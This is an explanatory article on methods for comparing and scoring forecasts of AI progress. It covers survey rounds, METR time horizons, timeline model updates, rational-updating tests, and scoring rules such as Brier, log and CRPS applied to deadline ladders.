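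Grace and colleagues say they don't know which explanation is right. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, the group tested questions by having people think aloud as they answered, and has kept the wording almost identical from year to year. Consistent wording helps measure changes in opinion, but it reproduces the discrepancy without revealing its cause. Researchers could find the cause with an experiment that gives half of the occupations group the assumption about disruption, and asks half of the group about all occupations before any particular one.

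In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own research areas had progressed towards human-level performance, and extrapolated from that pace. The median area would get there in 19 years, which is closer to the forecast for tasks (24 years) than to the one for occupations (93 years). This only weakly supports the tasks forecast of 2047, because half of the areas would take longer than the median and both milestones depend on the slowest area.

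### Checking that the definitions nest

Before calling a chain of answers incoherent, an analyst should check that the later milestone implies the earlier one. It does if every requirement of the earlier definition appears in the later one, in the same or a harder form. The Metaculus questions fail this check because the later definition has no requirement that matches the earlier one's Atari game. The analyst should also compare what has to happen for each milestone to count, since an AI can be feasible, created, tested, announced or widely used at quite different dates. Finally, the questions must make the same assumptions, which those in the AI Impacts survey don't.

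A question writer can guarantee the order by defining each milestone as everything in the previous one plus something more. But a bad test then remains part of every later milestone. If nobody bothers to test a new system on an old Atari game, the system can't meet any later milestone, however capable it is. It may be better to leave the test out and accept an order that is very likely but not guaranteed.

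In that case, the writer can add a question about the chance that the milestones will arrive in reverse order. A forecaster who puts that chance at 10% can consistently give the later milestone a probability eight points above the earlier one, but a forecaster who gives the same probabilities and says reversal is impossible has contradicted themselves and should review both answers. A similar question in the AI Impacts survey, asking whether machines that could do every task could still be unable to do some occupation, would have shown whether respondents thought the two milestones were the same.

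## Comparing forecasts made at different times

A forecaster's median date for a milestone may move from 2029 in one year's survey to 2030 in the next even if the forecaster doesn't expect slower progress than before. The forecaster may have learned only that the milestone didn't arrive during the year, or may have switched to a different method. The benchmark in the question may have been revised. If the date is a group's median, different people may have answered.

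### Fixed events and fixed horizons

A fixed-event forecast has the same target date whenever it is made, such as "by the end of 2030." A fixed-horizon forecast looks a set length of time ahead, so its target date depends on when it is made. "Within ten years" means by 2035 for someone who answers in 2025 and by 2038 for someone who answers in 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute used questions with both fixed and rolling end dates in the spring 2026 round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). One question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, and another about its impact on the United States over the next 20 years. If the panel answers both again in 2027, the second question's end date will move from 2046 to 2047, while the first question's will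 still be 2040.

Fixed-event forecasts are better for showing whether people have changed their minds, because every round is about the same event. Their uncertainty normally shrinks as the date approaches, though, so a narrower range in 2029 than in 2025 doesn't mean forecasters understand AI better. Fixed-horizon forecasts are about equally hard in every round, which makes them better for comparing how fast people expect progress to be. Someone who expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to gain 14 points over the next year, and says the same a year later, expects the same pace from a higher starting point.

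When a deadline ladder has one rung per year, forecasts for the same rung in every round form a fixed-event series, and forecasts taken one rung later each year form a fixed-horizon series.

### The effect of time alone

At the start of 2026, a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening by the end of that year, 40% by the end of 2027 and 55% by the end of 2028. The year passes, the event doesn't happen, and the forecaster learns nothing else. The futures in which it happened in 2026 are now impossible, and the remaining 80% of the probability has to be scaled up to 100%. If F(t) is the original chance of the event by date t, and s is the date reached without it, the new chance is

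(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

This gives (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80, or 25%, for the end of 2027 and (0.55 − 0.20)/0.80, or about 44%, for the end of 2028.

The table also shows the median, assuming that the forecaster originally gave a 65% chance by the end of 2029 and that probability is spread evenly within each year.

| | Start of 2026 | Start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 40% | 25% |
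| By the end of 2028 | 55% | 44% |
| Within one year | 20% | 25% |
| Within two years | 40% | 44% |
| Median date | September 2028 | July 2029 |
| Time until the median date | 32 months | 30 months |

The fixed-event probabilities fell, the fixed-horizon probabilities rose, and the median date moved ten months later, although the forecaster's view of AI had not changed. A journalist could accurately report either that the forecaster's timeline had lengthened by ten months or that the expected wait had shortened by two. A later median does not necessarily mean that a forecaster has become more sceptical.

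A forecaster may have changed their forecast even if their median date stays the same. Once 2026 has passed without the event, the original forecast implies only a 37.5% chance that it will happen by the start of September 2028. A forecaster who still gives that date as the median has raised the probability by 12.5 percentage points, to 50%.

The effect is much smaller for distant events. In the LEAP experts' median forecast, the chance that AGI has arrived, assuming it comes before 2100, rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, about 1.7 percentage points a year. If the chance of AGI in the year after the survey is 1%, a year without it makes the median arrival date less than four months later.

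### Testing whether revisions are rational

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of a good forecaster's next revision. The economist William Nordhaus turned this into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). If upward revisions of a fixed-event forecast tend to follow earlier upward revisions, the forecaster is probably taking in news too slowly.

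Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), proposed a test of how much forecasts move. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty by p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the two quantities match on average:

average of Σ (p_t − p_(t−1))² = average of [p_0 × (1 − p_0) − p_T × (1 − p_T)],

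where p_0 is the first forecast and p_T the last.

The forecaster from the previous example initially gave the event a 55% chance of happening by the end of 2028, so the initial uncertainty was 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. The table shows how that forecast changes if the only news each year is whether the event has happened.

| Event happens in | Chance | Successive forecasts | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
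| 2026 | 20% | 55%, 100% | 0.20 |
| 2027 | 20% | 55%, 44%, 100% | 0.33 |
| 2028 | 15% | 55%, 44%, 25%, 100% | 0.61 |
| Later or never | 45% | 55%, 44%, 25%, 0% | 0.11 |

The average movement, weighted by probability, is 0.2475, which equals the uncertainty that the outcome removes. Forecasters who overreact to news move more than this on average. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 60% and back twice has a movement of 0.36 but is no more certain than at the start.

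Both tests need many series, because a single series can look suspicious even if the forecaster is rational. In the table, the forecaster is rational in every outcome, but movement differs more than fivefold between them. The bottom row would also look suspicious in Nordhaus's test, because every revision is downward. But at the start of 2026, an 80% chance of a drop to 44% was exactly balanced by a 20% chance of a rise to 100%.

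Forecasts of AGI are especially prone to this problem. Until AGI arrives, we can only study series of forecasts from futures in which it hasn't, and in those futures a rational forecaster's predicted dates tend to move later. In addition, the tests apply to probabilities, not to the median dates that most people publish.

Collecting predicted dates from many forecasters helps less than it may seem, because they react to the same events. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception and were slightly too optimistic. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (November 2026) collected reactions to a single METR report on the pace of AI development, which had led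 several prominent forecasters to reconsider their dates at once. Ten people who revise their forecasts after reading the same report provide little more evidence about rational updating than one person does. A better test would use dozens of short-term questions on different subjects, all with known outcomes.

### The same panel nine months later

In the summer of 2025, LEAP first asked its panelists about AI's impact by 2040, and it repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at Level 10.

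The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average expected levels of people who had answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered both times, so new members can't have caused the shift. The passage of time can't have caused it either, since the question is about AI's standing in 2040 and nine months without a particular event don't rule out any level. The forecasters must have seen new evidence or reconsidered old evidence. But the results describe only those who stayed on the panel, and people who dropped out may have changed their minds differently.

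The average changes are small compared with the changes in individual answers. About 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one, while the other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Some of this is probably noise, because few people would divide their probability among so many levels the same way twice. Random noise mostly cancels in an average, so the average is a better guide to the panel's opinion than any one member's revision.

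The level that forecasters considered most likely changed more visibly. The share of experts who gave the highest probability to Level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from Level 7 to Level 8. These figures can overstate how much people changed their minds, because someone who goes from 36% on Level 7 and 34% on Level 8 to the reverse has changed each probability by only two points but is now counted under Level 8.

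Two rounds of forecasts give only one revision per person, so they can't show whether revisions are predictable. If LEAP repeats the question, researchers can check whether panelists who raised their forecasts in 2026 tend to raise them again.

### A forecast for December overtaken in May

Respondents to the same LEAP survey forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

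On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months left. Anyone who had answered in April had good reason to raise their forecast by 9 May. Surveys that stay open for weeks should record the date of each answer, so analysts can separate answers given before such news from those given after.

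Panelists also forecast when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' two medians imply different growth rates. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only about 1.2 more doublings, but if that happens in 2030, each doubling takes more than two years. Medians of separate questions needn't match exactly, and some experts may have expected a slowdown. A fixed-horizon question about the next doubling would have made it clear whether they did.

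METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If the 80% time horizon had grown at that rate from METR's May measurement, it would have passed eight hours in early October.

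However, a working week of about 40 hours should not be compared directly with the panel's 3.4 hours. METR's best-known figure is the 50% time horizon, which is longer than the 80% one. Readers discussing the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two had begun to grow at different rates after years of moving together, so no fixed ratio can convert one into the other. The tasks have also changed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The panel's medians were very probably too low, but finding out by how much would require an 80% measurement on the tasks named in the question.

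### Two rounds of the AI Impacts survey

Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the 50% date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues also report that the date for a 10% chance of machines that can do every task moved from 2029 to 2027.

Unlike LEAP's comparison, this one didn't match individual respondents. The first survey had 738 respondents from two conferences, and the second had nearly four times as many from six publication venues. A change in who responds can move the average even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if 80 academics say 30% and 20 company researchers say 60%, the average is 36%, but with 50 of each it is 45%. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four added venues had similar opinions to those from the original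 two, so the change in respondents is unlikely to explain the difference between the surveys' forecasts.

The question format can't explain the shift either. Even the fixed-years group of 2023, whose format tends to produce later dates, expected a 50% chance on tasks in 34 years, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. The passage of time alone would have made the dates slightly later, so most of the 13-year shift was probably a real change of opinion, after a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Without matched respondents, though, it is impossible to tell whether most people changed their forecasts a little or a few changed theirs a lot.

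Whether forecasts for narrower tasks moved earlier or later depends on the starting year. The 2022 and 2023 surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay. Between the two surveys, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also included in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, and three had earlier ones.

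Some of those later dates may reflect only the passage of time. If researchers in 2016 expected a task to become feasible in 2021 and they still considered it unachieved in 2023, the new date had to be later. This affects forecasts for tasks a few years away much more than forecasts for 2060. AI Impacts also kept the old tasks on the list whether or not its staff thought AI could already do them, so a later date may reflect disagreement about what counts as success.

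### The AI Futures Project's updates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in the year after it published its model in December 2025. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

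In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

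Only some of what changed in each update was evidence about AI.

| Update | New evidence | Changes to the method | Changes to the question or the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's version 1.1, a faster assumed trend and, for Kokotajlo, a lower requirement for an automated coder | None listed |
| August | Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding | Coding speed and company revenue added as ways to forecast | Forecasts now assume the fastest technically feasible progress, and Halstead gives a first forecast |
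| November | METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic | Simple extrapolations, and a version of the old model restricted to match the new estimate | The main milestone is now a superhuman AI researcher |

The assumption in the August row affects the forecast dates. If governments or companies might slow AI down, a forecast of what will happen should have later dates than a forecast of what is technically feasible. The team had not been clear about which it was giving, and some members had already been leaving out any slowdown. Part of any change between forecasts made before and after August could therefore come from clarifying the question.

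A simplified calculation shows roughly how much two of the April changes mattered. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. The table starts from the record of 1.5 hours in April 2026, with a work year of 2,000 hours and a constant doubling time.

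| Doubling time | Months to a three-year horizon | Months to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| 4 months | 47.9 | 41.5 |

Together, the two changes bring the milestone forward by about 24 months. If the faster trend is applied first, it accounts for 18 of those months and the lower requirement for 6. If the lower requirement is applied first, it accounts for 9 months and the faster trend for 16. Neither order is more correct, so an analyst should publish all four figures. The project's own model allows the trend to speed up, so its dates are earlier than these. Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half.

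Even this split doesn't fully separate evidence from method. The faster trend came partly from new models and partly from METR's revised tasks, and Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November.

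The team then kept the model and its range of inputs but used only the simulations that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. When they also required AI to have sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, the date became later, because that implies slower growth than in most of the selected simulations. These results update the old model on the new evidence, but the evidence had less than a 4% chance under that model, so the model itself may be wrong. The team discussed where it might have gone wrong. Simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

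Three revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence that the team reacts too slowly to news. If revisions were independent and equally likely to go up or down, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

### When the measurement changes

METR's time horizon measure has changed several times while people were forecasting it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes version 1.1 as using the same method as version 1.0 with a larger set of tasks. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The record can also stay the same because METR hasn't tested a model, since it doesn't promise to test every important release.

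Even without a revision, a single measurement may be too imprecise to show how much progress has occurred. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours. The record was then about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was soon estimated at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. But the 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no progress over the five-hour record to nearly four doublings.

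The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more stable across analyses than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that increase equals one to two months of progress, so this one choice in the analysis could move a forecast of when models reach 100 hours by the same amount.

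A constant doubling time for AI time horizons doesn't mean that AI ability grows at a constant rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Two forecasts of "one more doubling" made a few years apart may imply quite different amounts of progress.

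Some benchmarks routinely change their questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey at the end of 2025 in which the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, but the test's problems change over time, and the next set may be harder. A reader commented on the article that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and each further problem adds almost seven percentage points.

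When a benchmark has to be replaced, for instance because models have saturated it, testing the same models on both versions links the old series to the new one. Suppose three models have time horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours on the old tasks, and 1.1, 5 and 24 hours on the new ones. An old threshold of 8 hours is halfway between 4 and 16 in doublings, so the equivalent new threshold is halfway between 5 and 24 in doublings, or about 11 hours. Scaling the old threshold by the weakest model's ratio alone would give 8.8 hours, and using only the strongest model's would give 12. The models tested on both versions should therefore vary widely in ability.

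### A checklist for a comparable series

- Keep at least one fixed-event question in the same words in every round, and add a new deadline each year so that readers can also compare fixed horizons.
- Before comparing a new forecast with an old one, recalculate the old one on the assumption that the event hasn't happened yet.
- Record when each person answered, and note any major release or measurement that came out while the survey was open.
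- Give respondents a permanent code. Publish results for everyone and for those who answered both rounds, and compare the first-round answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed.
- If the wording, format or order of the questions has to change, give the old and new versions to random halves of the respondents for one round.
- State whether the forecast allows for deliberate slowdowns in AI development.
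- Name the benchmark's version, the success rate and the rule for later corrections, and keep a dated copy of the results page.
- When a benchmark is replaced, test at least three models of different ability on both versions. Ask forecasters about both for at least one round.
- When a forecasting model changes, run the old model on the new data and the new model on the old data, and publish both results alongside the new forecast.

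## Scoring a ladder and counting it as evidence

When a ladder's deadline passes, a single outcome settles every rung. An analyst can then score each rung as a separate yes-or-no question, or score the forecaster's whole distribution once. The choice can change which forecaster scores better, and scoring rungs separately can make one result look like several.

### One outcome, two scores

Suppose a forecaster gives the record score on a benchmark a 0.8 chance of reaching 60 by December, a 0.5 chance of reaching 70 and a 0.2 chance of reaching 80, and the record in December is 74.

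| Rung | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.8 | Reached (1) | 0.04 |
| 70 | 0.5 | Reached (1) | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.2 | Not reached (0) | 0.04 |

The errors add up to 0.33, so the mean Brier score is 0.11.

To score the whole distribution once, we subtract the probabilities of neighbouring rungs, which gives a probability for each interval. The forecaster gave a 20% chance to a record below 60, 30% to 60–70, 30% to 70–80 and 20% to 80 or more. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the interval that occurred, here ln 0.3, or about −1.20. A perfect forecast scores zero, and worse forecasts score lower. Fan and colleagues used this score to separate whether an event happens from when it happens.

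Both scores depend on the choice of rungs, so they are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same ladder. If the ladder also had rungs at 20 and 30, and the forecaster put 99% on each, the mean Brier score would improve from 0.11 to 0.066 without any extra insight. Narrower intervals make the log score worse. If the 70–80 interval were split in half, with 15% on each half, it would fall to ln 0.15, or −1.90.

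Metaculus tries to put question types on a common scale. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says its baseline score rescales the log score so that equal probabilities on all options earn 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. The forecaster in the example averages +45 on the three yes-or-no rungs but only +13 on the four intervals, even though the beliefs are the same. The yes-or-no baseline is easier to beat because it puts 50% on every rung, which implies that the record can't end up between 60 and 80.

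### Credit for near misses

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the rung-by-rung Brier score to a ladder with a rung at every possible value. With rungs ten points apart, we multiply the total squared error, 0.33, by ten to get 3.3. As the rungs get closer together, the sum becomes an integral, which *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) writes as

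CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value at or below x, and y is the outcome. The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 for values at or above the outcome and 0 for values below it. Lower is better, and the score is proper.

The example assumes that probability is spread evenly within each interval and that the outer intervals are also ten points wide. A rung at every whole number gives a score of 3.47 benchmark points, and the limit as the rungs get closer together, the CRPS, is 3.35. The CRPS of a forecast that is certain of one value is that value's distance from the outcome, so this forecast did about as well as a confident guess of 77 or 71.

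*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) splits the integral at the outcome. In the example, 2.69 of the 3.35 comes from values below 74 and 0.65 from values above it, because the forecaster put more probability on low records than on high ones.

The CRPS also rewards probability placed close to the outcome. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives an example with five intervals for the output of a wind farm. Two forecasters each put 60% on the middle interval, which turned out to be right. The first split the remaining 40% between the neighbouring intervals, and the second split it between the two furthest away. Their log scores are the same, and so are their Brier scores if we treat the intervals as unordered categories. But the squared errors of their cumulative probabilities add up to 0.08 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so the first gets the better CRPS.

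*Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) recommends this kind of score for grading medical images, where the order of the grades matters. It also suits many uses of AI forecasts. A regulator who prepared for a record of 79 will have little trouble if it is 81, but may struggle if it is 95.

Du (2020) argues for the log score in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objecting that the CRPS favours outcomes near the forecast's median even if the forecaster gave them almost no probability. Suppose someone expects a record between 50 and 60 if no major model comes out and between 80 and 90 if one does, with equal chances and nothing in between. If the record is 70, which they thought impossible, the CRPS is 6.67. If it is 55, in the middle of a range they expected, the CRPS is worse, at 7.92. The log score would be infinitely bad for 70.

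Du also shows that changing the scale of the metric can reverse a ranking under the CRPS but not under the log score. If METR measures a time horizon of 16 hours, a forecaster who was certain of 8 hours is closer in hours than one who was certain of 28 (off by 8 rather than 12), but further away in doublings (off by 1 rather than 0.8). Choosing the spacing of a ladder's rungs also implicitly chooses a scale, since rungs at 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours give equal weight to each doubling.

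Du recommends always including the log score. For AI ladders, publishing it alongside the CRPS is sensible, because the log score shows how much probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the CRPS shows how far off the rest of the probability was. The log score needs a limit on extreme answers, so Metaculus restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% and adds a small uniform layer to continuous ones.

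### Why five rungs are not five tests

If the record is much higher than a forecaster expected, their forecasts on several rungs will be wrong for the same reason. Counting these as separate failures exaggerates the evidence against the forecaster, just as counting several correct rungs as separate successes would exaggerate the evidence of skill.

Standard statistics gives a way to correct the count. Suppose m rung scores have the same variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent questions,

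n = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Five rungs with a correlation of ρ = 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent questions. Adding rungs hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

In 2024 Metaculus proposed a simpler remedy for its tournaments between forecasting bots and people. Each question in a group of N logically related questions gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), and an unrelated question gets a weight of 1. The table compares a group's total weight with the effective number from the formula.

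| Questions in group | Effective number at ρ = 0.8 | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 | Total under Metaculus's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.71 | 2.41 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 1.97 | 5.93 |

For three rungs, Metaculus's weights match a correlation of 0.5. For larger groups, they give more total weight than that correlation would, because the total keeps growing as questions are added. That may suit Metaculus's example of 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship, but it gives too much weight to a ladder of closely spaced thresholds. Metaculus acknowledges that the choice of weights is partly subjective and doesn't capture all the correlations between questions.

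A repeated question gets a weight of one half the second time it is asked, one third the third time, and so on, so four editions count as about two questions. This is partly because bots can copy earlier public forecasts. The discount may be too heavy for a yearly AI question, since a year of new models brings new evidence.

The weights can change rankings a great deal. One of Metaculus's own bots had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms. Weighting moved it from 13th place to 6th, while another bot, which had answered more than 100 questions, fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus's *Q4 AI Benchmarking Bots Are Closing the Gap* describes how the next tournament used weights to reduce the influence of related questions. The weights now count towards tournament rankings.

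Even 100 questions on varied subjects leave a wide margin of error. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus (2026) compared a team of top bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. If the questions had come in ladders of five with scores correlated at 0.8, they would have provided as much information as about 24 independent questions, and the interval would have been about twice as wide. A larger gap is easier to detect. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03 on 93 questions, and the whole interval was below zero.

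Weighting ladders can't correct for causes that different ladders share. For example, a strong new model can set records in mathematics, programming and general knowledge in the same week. An analyst can allow for this by grouping all the questions that one model settled, then checking whether the conclusion still holds when each group is left out in turn.

### The bias from scoring early

A question about whether AI will reach a threshold by December can resolve Yes in any month, but it can't resolve No until December. Until then, every such question that has resolved has resolved Yes, which makes optimistic forecasters look more accurate than they are.

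Metaculus illustrates this with 100 questions about whether different events will happen within ten years. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the period. One forecaster correctly gives 20% for every question, and another gives 50%. The table shows their mean Brier scores if events happen at the expected rate.

| Scored after | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Forecaster who says 20% | Forecaster who says 50% |
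|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Year 9 | 18 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Year 10 | 20 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The worse forecaster leads for nine years. Metaculus's tournament analysis dealt with this problem by leaving out every question that resolved before its scheduled date. Another solution is to use a deadline ladder. If forecasters also gave probabilities for the end of year 1, all 100 questions would have an answer on that date, and 98 of the answers would be No.

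Early resolution also affects incentives. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question, and if the question resolves early, the remaining days each score zero. Without this rule, forecasters could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at the start, when the question can only resolve Yes, and lowering their forecasts near the deadline.

### Cotra's reviews of her 2026 predictions

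The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) has Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 and two reviews of them from before the year ended. In January she listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. The table shows her assessment on 13 August.

| | Task at about 80% | Status | Task at about 20% | Status |
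|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
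| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the count of successes alone doesn't show that. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of December. About 60% of the time had passed by mid-August, so we would expect three by then if successes were equally likely throughout the year. There were two clear successes, a probable one, and a fourth if we count the mathematics but not the writing of the paper.

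This comparison isn't decisive either. AI abilities accumulate, so Cotra may have expected most of the successes late in the year, which would make three by August more than expected. Her conclusion also rests on how close AI seemed to the remaining tasks, which the count doesn't measure. She notes that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

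The review calls a prediction "falsified" once AI has done the task. That word doesn't suit the 80% tasks, because Cotra expected AI to succeed at them. The timing of the review wasn't neutral either, because news of AI proving theorems prompted her to look at the list again. Reviewing all ten tasks, including the failures, reduces the bias from responding to that news but doesn't remove the bias from scoring early. A task that AI has done stays done, so the remaining months could only add successes.

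 A task that AI has done stays done, so the remaining months could only add successes to the list.

The same asymmetry affects her numerical forecasts. In the January post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median of 169 for the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026. The record was 174 by November, so barring a change in the scale, her median was too low. If the record had been 160 at that point, the forecast would still have been open.

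Her earlier review on Planned Obsolescence discussed the 24-hour time-horizon forecast, which by March she considered too low. Reaching 24 hours by December would have taken about 2.3 doublings from the January record, and a model released in February was already 1.3 doublings above that record. This is better evidence than a list of early successes because it compares the pace of progress with the forecast, but it relies on one imprecise measurement.

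Cotra scored her forecasts for 2025 after the deadline and found errors in both directions. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% a week after her forecast. She underestimated AI companies' annualised revenue, which she expected to reach about $17 billion and which reached $30.5 billion. An interim review could have caught the low revenue forecast, but not the high benchmark forecasts.

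Measuring the pace of progress on every metric avoids much of this bias, because slow metrics count as well as fast ones. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) did this for AI 2027, the scenario of very rapid progress from 2025 through 2027 that their project published. In February, they found that quantitative metrics had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. Progress can be faster than Cotra predicted and still slower than AI 2027 predicted.

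The February figure also depends on how one counts related predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category figures. Averaging over categories, like weighting questions, stops a category with many predictions from dominating the result.

### What AI question families have shown

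In 2023, Javier Prieto analysed a Metaculus tournament for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the forecasts in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto looked at where each outcome fell in the crowd's distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles.

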